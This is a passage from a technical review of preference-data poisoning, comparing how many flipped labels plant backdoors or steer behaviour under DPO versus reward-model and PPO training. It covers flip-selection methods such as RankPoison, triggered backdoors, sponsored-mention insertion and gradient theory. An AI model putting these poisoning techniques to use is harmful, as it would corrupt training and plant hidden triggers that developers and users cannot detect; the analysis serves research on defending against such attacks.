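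It is therefore a mistake to quote 0.5% as the share of bad labels that DPO can tolerate, because careless annotators, and most malicious ones, produce flips without triggers. Studies of flips without triggers use far higher rates. *TPO* (2026), which proposes a more robust way of training on preferences, tests random and selected flips of this kind at rates from 10% to 40%.

### Comparing 0.5% with 5%

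Both groups tested Llama 2 7B on the same comparisons, so their results for that model can be compared directly. The table gives the lowest poisoning rates at which a triggered attack worked. For DPO, a backdoor counts as present once the reward gap reaches 2, an arbitrary but consistent threshold.

| Training method | Random flips | Selected flips |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 5% after two epochs, 4% after four | 0.5% after three epochs |
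| Reward model, then PPO | 5% after one epoch of PPO, 3% after two | tried only at 3%, with no stated outcome |

The two sides of the headline comparison differ in training method, how flips were chosen and number of epochs, and each of these could account for some of the difference. Within DPO, replacing selected flips with random ones raises the rate from 0.5% to 4 or 5%, which is the whole gap that people attribute to the training method. PPO became easier to steer with a second epoch, but neither group ran it for three, four or five.

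A PPO run with selected flips at 0.5 or 1% would settle the matter, but Pathmanathan and colleagues didn't do one. They rely on Rando and Tramèr's limited evidence that selecting flips doesn't help against PPO, and suggest that learning in two stages may protect it. The one PPO run with selected flips used a reward model to choose them, so neither group tested whether flips chosen with a DPO score would affect a model trained with PPO.

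Pathmanathan and colleagues report in the preprint that, with random flips on Llama 2, DPO "didn't show an additional vulnerability compared to PPO" and both methods failed when around 4 to 5% of the labels were flipped. Their DPO results fit this, with the reward gap after two epochs rising from 0.41 at 4% to 2.12 at 5%.

An appendix to the preprint has a more direct test. Pathmanathan and colleagues flipped a random 10% of comparisons and set β to 0.1 for both methods. They trained a reward model for one epoch and ran PPO for another, and gave DPO two epochs to compensate for learning its reward implicitly. The two methods performed similarly. This comparison is fairer than the headline one because it holds the flips and the amount of training roughly constant, but 10% is a poor rate for telling the methods apart. In the earlier PPO experiments, the backdoor was already well established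 at that rate. If DPO becomes corrupted at 2% and PPO at 5%, both would look badly corrupted at 10%.

The AAAI version leaves out both this test and the sentence about random flips. Pathmanathan and colleagues may have cut them for lack of space, which they mention elsewhere when referring readers to the preprint for more results. The preprint still has both in its June 2025 revision, made two months after the conference version came out, so they hadn't changed their minds. Both abstracts contrast 0.5% for DPO with at least 4% for PPO without mentioning that the flips behind the 0.5% were selected.

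Later authors have repeated the figure in that form. *SAFER* (2025), a paper about reward models, reports that "as little as 0.5% poisoned preference data" planted a backdoor, but doesn't mention how the attacker chose the data or how long training lasted. It also cites the work as evidence that reward models are vulnerable, although DPO doesn't train a reward model.

### Newer tests with random flips

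In the closest thing to a direct test, from 2026, Sanderson and colleagues also tried their random triggered flips on DPO, training for one epoch as with PPO. The results conflict with the finding that random flips affect both methods alike. On Qwen3 1.7B with clean supervised data, the DPO model complied with 92.8% of triggered harmful requests when 1.5% of comparisons (about 640) were corrupt, and with all such requests when 2% were corrupt. With the reward-model pipeline, compliance had stayed near zero even at 5% corruption.

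The difference is large and in the direction the headline suggests, and the attacker didn't need to select anything. However, Sanderson and colleagues set up the two methods differently. They updated all of the model's weights in DPO but used LoRA for PPO. They also set the KL penalty at 0.1 for DPO and 0.3 for PPO, and a stronger penalty should make a model harder to steer. They made PPO's learning rate 16 times as high to make up for LoRA. Qwen3 1.7B is also the model on which even the combined attack on supervised training and PPO failed.

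The two-trigger test on Llama 3 8B resolves the concern about the small model. With 1% of comparisons corrupted, DPO produced answers that a clean reward model scored at −5.23 on average with the preference trigger and 1.14 with no trigger. Corrupting 3% had hardly changed the scores in the reward-model route. The differences in β and LoRA still apply, and the starting model had already learned to respond to another trigger, which may have made the new one easier to learn.

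These results also show that the threshold for DPO can vary widely. Random flips at 1% had no effect on Llama 2 after two epochs in the Maryland experiments, while Sanderson and colleagues got almost complete compliance from a different model at 1.5% after one epoch. Their trigger was an ordinary sentence asking for an honest answer, which might be easier to connect with compliance than an arbitrary string. Another possible cause is the use of LoRA. If LoRA needs a much higher learning rate than full training, as they assumed for PPO, then Pathmanathan and colleagues used a fairly low rate, about three times what Sanderson and colleagues used for full training. That would help explain why they needed so many epochs, and it would mean that the equal thresholds for DPO and PPO on Llama 2 were partly a coincidence of settings.

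DPO can also resist poisoning. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the pairs in Anthropic's preference data and trained Pythia and Qwen on the data for one epoch, using DPO with LoRA. The resulting backdoor worked only 30% of the time on Pythia and 7% on Qwen, although both models had learned the poisoned preferences. After training, Pythia gave the attacker's response a higher probability than the alternative in 98.7% of the poisoned pairs, up from 6.5%, and Qwen did so in 99.6%, up from 1.3%. One explanation in the paper is that DPO rewards a model for ranking one response above another, but the higher-ranked response can still be too improbable for the model to write.

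## Reward-model pipelines steered by small numbers of chosen flips

A separate reward model does not reliably protect a language model from flipped labels. The 5% figure comes from attackers who wanted a trigger that would make the model comply with any harmful request. Attackers with narrower goals changed the final model by flipping between 1% and 5% of comparisons, without editing any prompts, and one attack on the reward model alone succeeded completely at 0.3%. These experiments cast doubt on the 5% figure for reward models, but they don't show which method is easier to steer because none of them ran DPO on the same flips.

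### Longer answers through PPO

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, carried an attack called RankPoison through PPO. They aimed to make a model write longer answers, which cost more because providers charge by length, while keeping it safe enough to avoid suspicion. They trained LLaMA-7B, an early open-weight model from Meta, on the harmlessness labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of about 330,000 comparisons. At a flip rate of 5%, the attacker flipped roughly 16,500 labels.

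RankPoison chooses which comparisons to flip in three steps. It first keeps only those whose preferred response is shorter, so that every flip rewards length. It then discards those whose two responses get very different scores from a clean reward model, because flipping them would do the most damage to safety training. Finally, it flips the remaining comparisons with the largest difference in length.

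As a baseline, Wang and colleagues flipped 5% of the comparisons at random after the first step. These flips also all favor longer responses, so they are more targeted than the random flips in the earlier PPO experiments.

| Measure | No flips | Random flips toward length | RankPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model prefers the longer response | 41.5% | 46.1% | 50.2% |
| Reward model prefers the safer response | 69.9% | 69.9% | 69.0% |
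| Average answer length after PPO, in tokens | 63.1 | 73.5 | 85.6 |
| Answers longer than the clean model's | – | 57.1% | 73.1% |
| Harmful answers after PPO | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% |

RankPoison made answers 36% longer on average, against 16% for random flips. The share of harmful answers rose by a third, so Wang and colleagues overstate the result when they say that it maintained good safety performance. It still did much less harm than random flips, because of its second step. Without that step, answers were 84% longer than the clean model's, but 16.7% of them were harmful.

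The reward model changed surprisingly little. The clean one favored the shorter response in most comparisons, while the corrupted one favored neither shorter nor longer responses. Rando and Tramèr found the reverse at a poisoning rate of 4%, where the reward model's judgments flipped almost completely on triggered prompts but the language model stayed safe.

The difference in goals probably explains much of this. A policy can make almost any answer a little longer, so PPO can reinforce longer answers on every prompt. In the earlier attack, PPO could reinforce harmful answers only on the one prompt in 25 that carried the trigger.

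RankPoison failed when it flipped 1% of the comparisons, and Wang and colleagues put the minimum at 3%, or about 9,900. Running PPO for more than one epoch made the answers even longer. Rando and Tramèr likewise got a stronger backdoor from a second epoch.

When Wang and colleagues flipped 5% of preference labels to favor responses with more exclamation marks, the trained model used exclamation marks in 76% of its answers, compared with 1.7% for a model trained without the flips.

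### Chosen flips that worked where random ones failed

Wang and colleagues repeated the length attack on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. RankPoison raised the average answer length from 42.3 to 55.1 tokens, while flipping randomly chosen comparisons to favor the longer answer left it at 42.5. Both attacks flipped 5% of the comparisons, about 2,100, so the difference came from which comparisons were flipped.

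RankPoison's results are the best evidence so far that selecting flips can help an attacker against PPO. Pathmanathan and colleagues had assumed otherwise. The results don't show that selected flips with a trigger would work against PPO at 0.5%, because RankPoison ranks comparisons by length and has an easier goal.

Results on other models were mixed. With LLaMA-13B, RankPoison lengthened answers by 24% and random flips lengthened them by 12%. With OPT-6.7B, another open model from Meta, RankPoison lengthened answers by only 12%, and half of the answers were longer than the clean model's. Wang and colleagues report one figure per setting without error bars, so small differences may be noise.

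### A trigger that was already in the prompts

Wang and colleagues also built a triggered version that adds nothing to the prompts, so an annotator who can't edit prompts could attempt it. The trigger was a question beginning with "How", and they flipped labels only on comparisons that already contained one. Fewer than a quarter of the prompts had the trigger, so flipping 5% of the whole dataset meant flipping more than a fifth of those comparisons.

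The trigger worked in the reward model. On "How" questions, the model scored the longer response higher in 64.8% of comparisons, up from 32.9%. On other questions, the share rose only from 43.6% to 44.3%.

PPO made the separation between "How" questions and other questions less clear. Answers to "How" questions became 24% longer, but answers to other questions also became 14% longer. Safety changed even less predictably. The reward model's accuracy at identifying the safer response fell from 71.0% to 60.2% on "How" questions and did not change on other questions. Yet the share of harmful answers rose only from 1.9% to 2.6% on "How" questions, while it rose from 8.5% to 14.3% on other questions.

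Tests of the reward model therefore poorly predict what the policy will do, whether the results are alarming or reassuring. Wang and colleagues found the same when they varied how long they trained the reward model. One epoch of training produced the reward model with the strongest preference for long responses, but the policy trained against it wrote the shortest responses of the three policies they compared.

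### Complete success at 0.3%, on the reward model

The most extreme figure comes from *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), four of whose researchers also worked on RankPoison. The attacker flips labels, without changing any text, to promote or demote one outcome, such as a single response in the dataset. A promotion attack succeeds to the extent that the reward model scores the target at least as high as the alternatives.

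They tested this in four domains: safety training for a language model, simulated robots, Atari games and Amazon product recommendations. To make promotion hard, they chose to promote the outcome that a clean reward model rated lowest. The table gives approximate success rates for the best promotion attack in each case.

| Domain | Success in promoting the target |
|---|---|
| Language-model safety | 100% at 0.3% |
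| Amazon recommendations | 60–70% at 1%, 100% at 5% |
| Simulated robot, Hopper | 60% at 5%, 90% at 10% |
| Simulated robots, Reacher and Walker2D | 50% at 10% |
| Atari games | 50% at 5% |

The language-model experiment used LLaMA-7B and a release of PKU-SafeRLHF with 30,000 comparisons, so 0.3% is about 90 flips. Demoting the highest-rated response also succeeded completely at that rate. Overall accuracy on held-out comparisons barely dropped, and none of the three defenses tested made a significant difference. The defenses were removing comparisons that looked anomalous, removing those that the model fitted worst, and randomizing the labels.

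The 0.3% figure is accurate, but the dataset made the attack much easier. PKU-SafeRLHF draws on a limited set of prompts and responses, and the same ones appear in many comparisons. An attacker who wants to promote a response can find comparisons in which it, or a very similar response, was rejected and flip those labels. Few honest labels against the response then remain. In a dataset where every response appears once, the attacker would have to use looser similarities, and the results from robots and Atari games suggest that success can then require far more flips. Wu and colleagues ran the language-model experiment only once because of its cost, and the other experiments five times.

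The attacker in that experiment also needed the dataset and either a clean reward model or a way to represent each response numerically, in order to rank comparisons by their similarity to the target. Wu and colleagues tested weaker attackers on the robots and games. Success fell fairly slowly as attackers saw less of the data, and on the robots, not knowing the reward model's design made little difference.

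Dishonest annotators might make these flips. According to the paper, only 70 annotators labeled the full PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, so four dishonest ones could corrupt nearly 6% of it. But those four could flip only the comparisons assigned to them, and might never see the 90 that matter.

### From the corrupted reward model to a policy

Wu and colleagues trained policies on corrupted reward models only in the language-model domain. They measured how often the trained policy chose a randomly selected target response to a prompt. It did so less than 1% of the time with clean data, 93% with 1% of labels flipped (about 300 comparisons), 93.5% with 3% flipped, and 99% with 5% flipped.

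The reported effect on the policy is large, at a fifth of the rate that Rando and Tramèr needed, but the experiment takes up only one short paragraph and a three-column table. Wu and colleagues don't name the reinforcement-learning algorithm, describe the prompts or explain how the policy "chooses" a response. The last omission matters a great deal because a policy that picked from a fixed list could always find the response that the reward model had learned to favor, while a language model that writes its own text might never produce it. Wu and colleagues also didn't train a policy at 0.3%, so that headline rate applies only to the reward model.

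### Inserting comparisons instead of flipping them

An attacker who can add text to the dataset can try to overcome this obstacle by training the policy to write responses that the reward model will score highly. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, did this with comparisons containing responses that praised or criticized a named target, such as Coca Cola or Pfizer. In most of them, the preferred response mentioned the target with the intended sentiment. They added 3,500 comparisons to a dataset of 349,000 from Reddit (1%) and 2,000 to Anthropic's helpfulness data (4.6%). They also added the planted responses to the supervised fine-tuning data, where these responses made up 5.1% and 2.3% of the examples, respectively.

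Policy optimization used best-of-N training instead of PPO. The 11-billion-parameter language model generated 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model selected the best one, and the language model then trained on the selected answers. This process ran for three rounds.

In 18 of 24 combinations of dataset, target and sentiment, mentions with the intended sentiment increased over the rounds and reached at least 10% of top-ranked answers. In the most successful cases, all with positive sentiment, the model mentioned the target in at least 95% of its top-ranked answers, even when the prompt was unrelated. Negative sentiment was harder to produce, and in five cases mentions stayed at 3% or below.

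An attack's success depended on how often the supervised model already mentioned the target with the right sentiment before optimization. Every attack worked when this happened in more than 5.3% of samples. Baumgärtner and colleagues infer that an attacker who can corrupt only the reward model would probably need a target that the clean language model already mentions often. They didn't train a policy under those conditions, but Sanderson and colleagues likewise found that an attack through PPO had to corrupt both stages.

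### Newer attacks

Sanderson and colleagues also put a DPO stage between supervised training and PPO, using Llama 3 8B, and corrupted 5% of the reward model's comparisons. DPO on clean data largely suppressed the backdoor from supervised training, and the corrupted reward model did not bring it back. When they corrupted the DPO data as well, the backdoor persisted through PPO. In these runs, the corrupted reward model helped preserve a behavior the policy already had, but was much less able to create one. A developer who uses the same corrupted comparisons for DPO and then for a reward model could therefore be exposed even if the reward-model stage would have been safe by itself.

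Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, consider a different attacker, a training tool that secretly edits its users' data. The tool detects comparisons about hate speech and flips some or all of them before training the reward model. In their experiments, a quarter of the 6,192 comparisons were about hate speech, and they flipped between 25% and 100% of these, or about 6% to 25% of the whole set. After one epoch of PPO, the scores of answers from three sizes of GPT-2 had shifted even at the lowest rate. They plot the shifts but give no numerical summary and no comparison with random flips. The models are also tiny by current standards, with at most 762 million parameters, and the reward models trained on unflipped data were right only about 66% of the time.

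Published attacks may also use more flips than they need. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) starts from any existing set of flips and searches for a smaller one that would train the same reward model. Such a set can exist because many different sets of labels produce the same reward model when its internal features are fixed. The reduction is greatest when the dataset is large relative to the number of features. RankPoison's 3% is therefore not a proven minimum. However, the method preserves the effect on the reward model and assumes that the developer then finds the best possible policy for it, which PPO may not do.

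None of these attacks was tested on GRPO with a learned reward model, the combination used for Beam. Sanderson and colleagues leave GRPO out because, they say, its rewards come from fixed rules and involve no preference labels, which isn't true of Beam.

### Which results conflict with the quoted comparison

The policy experiment by Wu and colleagues conflicts most directly with the claim that reward-model pipelines need 4 to 5%. They report near-total success at 1%, with no trigger. The missing details make the experiment weak evidence about models that write free text, but it is enough to rule out 4 to 5% as a general minimum. RankPoison's 3% threshold conflicts with the claim only slightly, and Rando and Tramèr had themselves produced some backdoors at that rate.

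The 0.3% figure describes a reward model, and Rando and Tramèr's reward model was also badly corrupted at 0.5%, so the results do not conflict. The attacker in *Best-of-Venom* was stronger, writing new responses and also corrupting the supervised data. Entezami and Naseh's lowest rate is above 5%.

Without a trigger, RankPoison changed a PPO-trained model by flipping 3% of the labels, whereas Pathmanathan and colleagues used selected flips at 25% against DPO. This difference alone doesn't show that PPO is easier to steer, because the attacks had different goals. Pathmanathan and colleagues wanted to make the model harmful, and the unflipped labels in a harmlessness dataset all work against that. Those labels have little to do with length, so they counteract an attack aimed at longer answers much less. Training with DPO on RankPoison's flipped labels would show how much of the difference comes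 from the goal and how much from the training method.

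## What one flipped label does to each objective

In the simplified models that theorists study, a flipped label changes the DPO and reward-model objectives in the same way, and both methods arrive at the same policy if optimization runs to completion. The lack of a separate scorer between the labels and the language model's weights therefore doesn't explain DPO's lower figure in these models. The same mathematics helps explain why DPO is easier to steer at a low β and why triggered attacks need so few flips.

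### A constant shift in the gradient

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, worked out how the DPO gradient changes when an attacker flips one label. Their theorem covers log-linear policies, which give each response the probability

π(y | x) = exp(θ·ψ(x, y)) / Σ exp(θ·ψ(x, y′)), summing over all responses y′

Here ψ(x, y) is a list of numbers, called features, that describe response y to prompt x. A feature might measure how cautious the response is. θ is a list of weights, one for each feature, and θ·ψ is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight. Training changes only θ.

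Now take a comparison between responses y₁ and y₂. Let o be +1 if the label prefers y₁ and −1 if it prefers y₂, and let Δψ = ψ(x, y₁) − ψ(x, y₂) be the difference between their features. Both probabilities have the same denominator, so it cancels from their ratio, and the log of the ratio is just θ·Δψ. If θ₀ stands for the reference model's weights, the implicit reward of y₁ exceeds that of y₂ by β(θ − θ₀)·Δψ. The DPO loss for the comparison is therefore

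−log σ(o β(θ − θ₀)·Δψ)

Let p = σ(β(θ − θ₀)·Δψ), the probability that the current model assigns to a preference for y₁. With a label for y₁, the gradient of the loss is −β(1 − p)Δψ. With a label for y₂, it is +βpΔψ. Subtracting one from the other removes p, and in general

change in gradient from a flip = o β Δψ

where o is the label before the flip. The current weights θ don't appear in the result.

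When p is 0.5, a correct label pushes the model toward y₁ at half of full strength, and a flipped label pushes it away at half. When p is 0.95, the correct label pushes at only 5% of full strength because there is little left to correct, while the flipped label pushes the other way at 95%. The two strengths add up to 100% in both cases, so a flip changes the gradient by the same amount at the end of training as at the beginning.

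The shift varies from one comparison to another. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) measured how much the choice of comparisons matters. They trained log-linear policies on 160,000 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. In 35,256 of these, the two responses had identical features, so Δψ was zero and flipping the label would have no effect. They then flipped 48,000 labels (30%), chosen in three ways, and measured the KL divergence between each resulting policy and one trained on clean data. The divergence was 0.041 for random flips and 0.155 for flips with the longest shifts. It was 0.289, about seven times the random result, for flips whose shifts added up in a direction the attacker had picked.

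### The same shift in a reward model

Yang and colleagues prove a matching result for the reward-model route, assuming the reward is linear in the same features, r(x, y) = φ·ψ(x, y), with its own weights φ. The score gap φ·Δψ replaces β(θ − θ₀)·Δψ in the loss, so a flip changes the gradient by o Δψ, the same change as in DPO but without the factor β. Zhou and colleagues likewise reduce both methods, under linear assumptions, to logistic regression, a standard way of predicting a yes-or-no label from a list of numbers, here the feature differences Δψ.

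A flipped label acts as directly on the reward model's gradient as it does on DPO's. The reward-model pipeline differs in having a second stage, but Yang and colleagues don't follow the flip through it. They note that the effect on the final policy may depend on the reinforcement-learning algorithm, the KL penalty and the kinds of policy available.

For a neural network, the formula still holds exactly if Δψ is replaced with the difference between the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities (for DPO) or scores (for a reward model). Those gradients change as the weights change, so a flip no longer contributes a constant shift. This may be why Pathmanathan and colleagues got worse results on language models when they chose flips by gradient direction than when they used a simple DPO score. On a much smaller nonlinear policy, with eight hidden units on top of frozen features, Yang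 and colleagues could still choose flips from the gradients at the attacker's target. Flipping 30% of labels this way moved the policy by 0.213 in KL divergence.

The experiments in the original paper were also small. Yang and colleagues used random matrices and comparisons from the Stanford dataset, with features from DistilBERT, a small text encoder whose weights they kept frozen. In one test, they picked seven of 50 comparisons and computed the combined shift from flipping them. Two search methods each identified the seven from that shift, and retraining on the flipped data moved the policy clearly away from the clean one. The researchers did not train a model that writes text, and they chose the 14% flip rate themselves. The tests support the algebra but don't show how few flips would steer a language model.

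### One prompt and 100 comparisons

The equal effects on the gradient matter because DPO and the reward-model pipeline can also arrive at the same final policy, as a small example shows. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the reference model produces each half the time. Of 100 labeled comparisons between them, 70 favor A.

The reward model fits these labels best when its score gap predicts a 70% preference for A, which is a gap of ln(70/30) = 0.847. The exact solution of the KL-penalized objective then multiplies the reference model's odds by exp(0.847/β). With β = 0.1, the log-odds of A are 8.47, so the policy generates A about 4,800 times as often as B. DPO fits β times the log-odds directly to the same labels. Its loss is lowest when that product equals 0.847, so the log-odds are again 8.47.

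The table shows what happens on either route as an attacker flips labels from A to B.

| Flips | Labels for A | Reward gap | Log-odds of A, β = 0.1 | Answers that are A, β = 0.1 | Answers that are A, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 0.847 | 8.47 | 99.98% | 84.5% |
| 1 | 69 | 0.800 | 8.00 | 99.97% | 83.2% |
| 10 | 60 | 0.405 | 4.05 | 98.3% | 69.2% |
| 15 | 55 | 0.201 | 2.01 | 88.2% | 59.9% |
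| 20 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 21 | 49 | −0.040 | −0.40 | 40.1% | 48.0% |
| 25 | 45 | −0.201 | −2.01 | 11.8% | 40.1% |

Reversing the preference takes 21 flips in either DPO or a reward-model pipeline. With β = 0.1, the first ten flips cut the reward gap by more than half, but the policy still writes A 98% of the time. After 15 more flips, it writes A 12% of the time. A model's answers can therefore change suddenly without a sudden change in the reward.

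*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this equality. It holds for any finite set of comparisons, and the proof does not depend on whether the labels are correct. The equality requires that the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions, that both routes optimize exactly, and that the developer's model can represent the best possible policy.

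Every policy is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward, so if the separate reward model learns the same function that DPO learns implicitly, the reinforcement-learning stage can only return the policy that DPO already found. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that with unlimited data the two routes perform equally well even if neither model can represent the true reward, as long as both can represent the same set of reward functions. In the linear case, both routes also have the same optimal weights and need the same amount of data.

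### Why a low β makes flips more powerful

The theorem seems to conflict with the experiments about the effect of β. The gradient shift o β Δψ shrinks as β does, and Yang and colleagues remark that a smaller β weakens each flip, so an attacker may need more flips. But Pathmanathan and colleagues found that a lower β made DPO easier to steer in Llama 2.

Substituting u = β(θ − θ₀) removes most of the conflict, because the loss for each comparison becomes −log σ(o u·Δψ), which doesn't contain β. The best-fitting u and the change in u that a flip causes are therefore the same for every β. But the policy's weights are θ₀ + u/β, so a flip moves them by the change in u divided by β. In the example, the first flip lowers the reward gap by 0.047, so the log-odds fall by 0.47 when β is 0.1 and by 0.09 when β is 0.5.

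The gradient calculation gives the same answer. A flip shifts the gradient, and the weights must move until it is zero again. How far they move also depends on the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Yang and colleagues' formulas for log-linear DPO show that the shift is proportional to β and the curvature to β². Dividing the shift by the curvature gives a movement proportional to 1/β.

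The remark about weaker flips assumes that the attacker's target in gradient space stays fixed, but that target generally shrinks as β falls. Yang and colleagues also add a penalty to the loss, (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖², which discourages large changes to the weights. In terms of u, the penalty is (λ/2β²)‖u‖², so for a given u it grows as β falls. If the penalty is strong enough, a low β does protect against flips. In the example, lowering β from 0.1 starts to weaken a flip only if λ is above about 0.2. The DPO loss that Rafailov and colleagues proposed has no such penalty.

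Short training runs can also hide the effect. The first step of ordinary gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to β, so a low β would slow an attack at the start. Adam, a widely used optimizer, largely cancels this slowdown by rescaling the gradient.

A low β has the same effect in a reward-model pipeline that reaches its optimum, because the reward gap doesn't depend on β and the second stage divides the gap by β. Sanderson and colleagues compared DPO at β = 0.1 with PPO at β = 0.3. The same error in the reward would move a fully optimized policy's log-odds three times as far at DPO's setting as at PPO's.

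### How honest labels protect other prompts

All 100 labels in the example are for one prompt. Preference datasets often have only one comparison per prompt, so the effect of a flip depends on how much the model generalizes from one prompt to others.

Suppose a dataset has 100 prompts with one comparison each, every original label favors the more cautious response, and an attacker flips one label. If the model has a separate parameter for each prompt, the flipped label is its only evidence about that prompt, so its preference reverses on that prompt and stays the same on the other 99.

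If the model instead has to fit all 100 labels with a single parameter for caution, the best fit is a reward gap of ln(99/1) = 4.6, and the predicted preference for caution drops from 100% to 99%. With β = 0.1 and equal reference odds, the log-odds of the cautious response are still 4.6/0.1 = 46, so the policy practically never writes the careless response, even on the prompt with the flipped label.

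If all the comparisons depend on a single parameter, they have the same Δψ in the theorem, so the 99 correct labels directly counteract the flipped one. If each comparison has its own parameter, each Δψ points in a different direction and no correct label counteracts the flip. The smoothing from shared parameters protects a DPO policy as much as it protects a reward model, provided that both share parameters across comparisons in the same way.

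Smoothing also makes a successful attack more damaging. With a single parameter, the attacker needs 51 flips, but those flips reverse the preference on every prompt. Attacks on harmlessness without a trigger resemble this case, which helps explain why Pathmanathan and colleagues had to flip a quarter of the labels even though they chose which ones to flip. Language models fall between the two extremes because they generalize across prompts but also have enough parameters to memorize individual comparisons.

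### Why a trigger defeats the averaging

With a trigger, the attacker's flipped labels don't have to outweigh the honest ones. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 comparisons between a cautious and a careless response, with 700 labels favoring caution, and the attacker flips five of those 700. Without a trigger, a model with one parameter for caution fits 695 labels against 305. At β = 0.1, the log-odds of a cautious answer fall from 8.47 to 8.24, and the attacker would need 201 flips to make them negative.

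Now suppose the attacker also adds a trigger to those five prompts, and the model has a second parameter that affects the reward gap only when the trigger is present. The caution parameter fits the 995 ordinary comparisons, and the log-odds on ordinary prompts are almost unchanged at 8.40. Only the five flipped comparisons provide evidence about the trigger parameter, and all five favor the careless response. The exact fit therefore reverses the preference completely whenever the trigger appears, and would do so even with a single triggered comparison.

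The model needs a feature that combines the trigger with the kind of response, such as one for careless answers to triggered prompts. A feature that recorded only whether the prompt contains the trigger would have the same value for both responses and would cancel from Δψ.

Exact fitting makes triggered attacks look easier than they were in the experiments on Llama 2. A real model also starts out cautious on triggered prompts, and what it learns about the trigger has to outweigh that caution before training stops. How much the trigger overcomes the caution depends on the number of triggered comparisons and how often training repeats them. More epochs can therefore partly make up for fewer flips, as they did for both DPO and PPO.

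The argument also implies that the number of triggered comparisons should matter more than their share of the data, because extra ordinary comparisons add no evidence about the trigger. This agrees with what Souly and colleagues found for poisoned documents. The argument gives no reason to expect DPO and a reward model to differ in this respect.

### What the equality leaves out

In practice, the two routes give different results even when no labels are deliberately flipped and the models are closely matched. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia language models to write summaries, starting the policies and reward models from the same checkpoint and using the same comparisons. In the two-stage version, the policy wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, the reward model picked the best and worst, and DPO trained the policy on those pairs. GPT-4o preferred the resulting summaries to those from ordinary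 DPO, although both versions used the same optimizer and settings.

One cause may be that the two kinds of model are not interchangeable. A reward model takes a finished response and outputs one number, whereas DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens, and each token's probability has to reflect everything that might follow it. Swamy and colleagues found that the implicit rewards predicted held-out preferences less accurately than separate reward models of the same size.

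Shi and colleagues constructed a two-token task in which this difference affects how much data each method needs. The reward for the first token depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, a reward model trained to look for such a simple rule has error that shrinks as k log(d)/n, while DPO's error shrinks as d/n. If ten of 1,000 features matter, DPO's error is about 14 times as large, ignoring constants. A reward model that can learn the rule from fewer unflipped labels might also average out scattered flips better, but the analysis doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the only errors are ordinary disagreements between annotators.

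However, Shi and colleagues show that DPO can outperform a reward-model pipeline when the reward model is too limited to represent people's preferences but the policy isn't. Developers often make the reward model smaller than the policy to save computation, as OpenAI did when it trained a policy with 175 billion parameters against a reward model with 6 billion.

β also affects how well the simplified theory describes a neural network. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that linear approximations to both methods become accurate when β is large enough to keep the policy close to the reference model. The constant gradient shift should therefore be a better guide at high β than at β = 0.1, the value used in most of the DPO attacks.

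Exact optimization is also often impossible. When all the labels for a parameter agree, as they do for the trigger in the example, the best-fitting reward gap is infinite. Neither method can reach it, so the result depends on when the developer stops training. DPO and PPO have different learning rates, numbers of steps and limits on each update, and the theorem does not imply that they would stop at the same point.

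PPO learns only from responses that the policy generates during training. Suppose the reference model generates B once in a million answers, and flipped labels have led the reward model to score B two points above A, the usual answer. At β = 0.1, the exact optimum would generate B about 500 times as often as A. But a policy that generated 30,000 answers to the prompt, with B still at its original probability, would have only a 3% chance of producing B even once. DPO can learn from B without sampling it, because B is already in the dataset. But B may still be too improbable to appear after DPO training, as seems to have happened in the poisoning tests on Pythia and Qwen.

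## Proved bounds on the number of labels an attacker needs

In the simplified models, DPO and the reward-model pipeline have the same optimum, but this leaves open how many flipped labels it takes to move that optimum and whether the number differs between the two methods. Theorists have published four relevant sets of bounds, and none proves that an attacker needs fewer flipped labels against DPO than against a reward-model pipeline. One set favors an unusually cautious reward-model method, one favors DPO, and two don't distinguish between the approaches.

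An "upper bound" can have opposite implications for the developer in different papers. An upper bound on damage is reassuring because it limits the harm that any attack with a given number of bad labels can do, though it doesn't show that any attack reaches that limit. An upper bound on the number of labels an attacker needs is worrying because it comes from constructing an attack that works, at least in the paper's theoretical model. A lower bound on that number rules out attacks with fewer labels but doesn't show that an attack with that many succeeds.

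### How much reward bad labels can cost

Zhou and colleagues bound the reward lost when an attacker can set the labels of up to a share α of the comparisons. Lost reward is the average true reward of a good policy minus that of the trained one. For the reward-model pipeline, they assume that the true reward is linear in known features, and for DPO, that the best policy is log-linear.

In the logistic regression to which both routes reduce, the weights to estimate for a reward model are those of the true reward. For DPO, they are β times the difference between the best policy's weights and the reference model's. Leaving out a regularization term and the dependence on the desired confidence level, the bounds are

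reward-model route: lost reward ≤ C · √(d · κ_target) · (√α + √(d/n)) / γ

DPO: lost reward ≤ C · B · √κ_all · (√α + √(d/n)) / γ

Here d is the number of features, n the number of comparisons, B a limit on the size of the weights, and C an unspecified constant. The two κ terms measure coverage, which is how well the responses in the data represent those a policy would generate. γ is the slope of the sigmoid at the largest score gap the model allows, so it shrinks exponentially as that gap grows.

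More data shrinks the √(d/n) term but not the √α term. Raising the poisoning rate α from 0.5% to 5% multiplies √α by about 3.2, from 0.071 to 0.224, on both routes.

The square root may come from the method of proof. An earlier analysis by Mandal and colleagues, which also let the attacker corrupt features, had α^(1/4) instead, which increases only 1.8 times when the poisoning rate rises tenfold. When the data vary enough in every feature direction, Zhou and colleagues get a term proportional to α, which would rise tenfold. They also note that the best known lower bound on damage, from a related reinforcement learning problem, is proportional to α, so √α may be too pessimistic.

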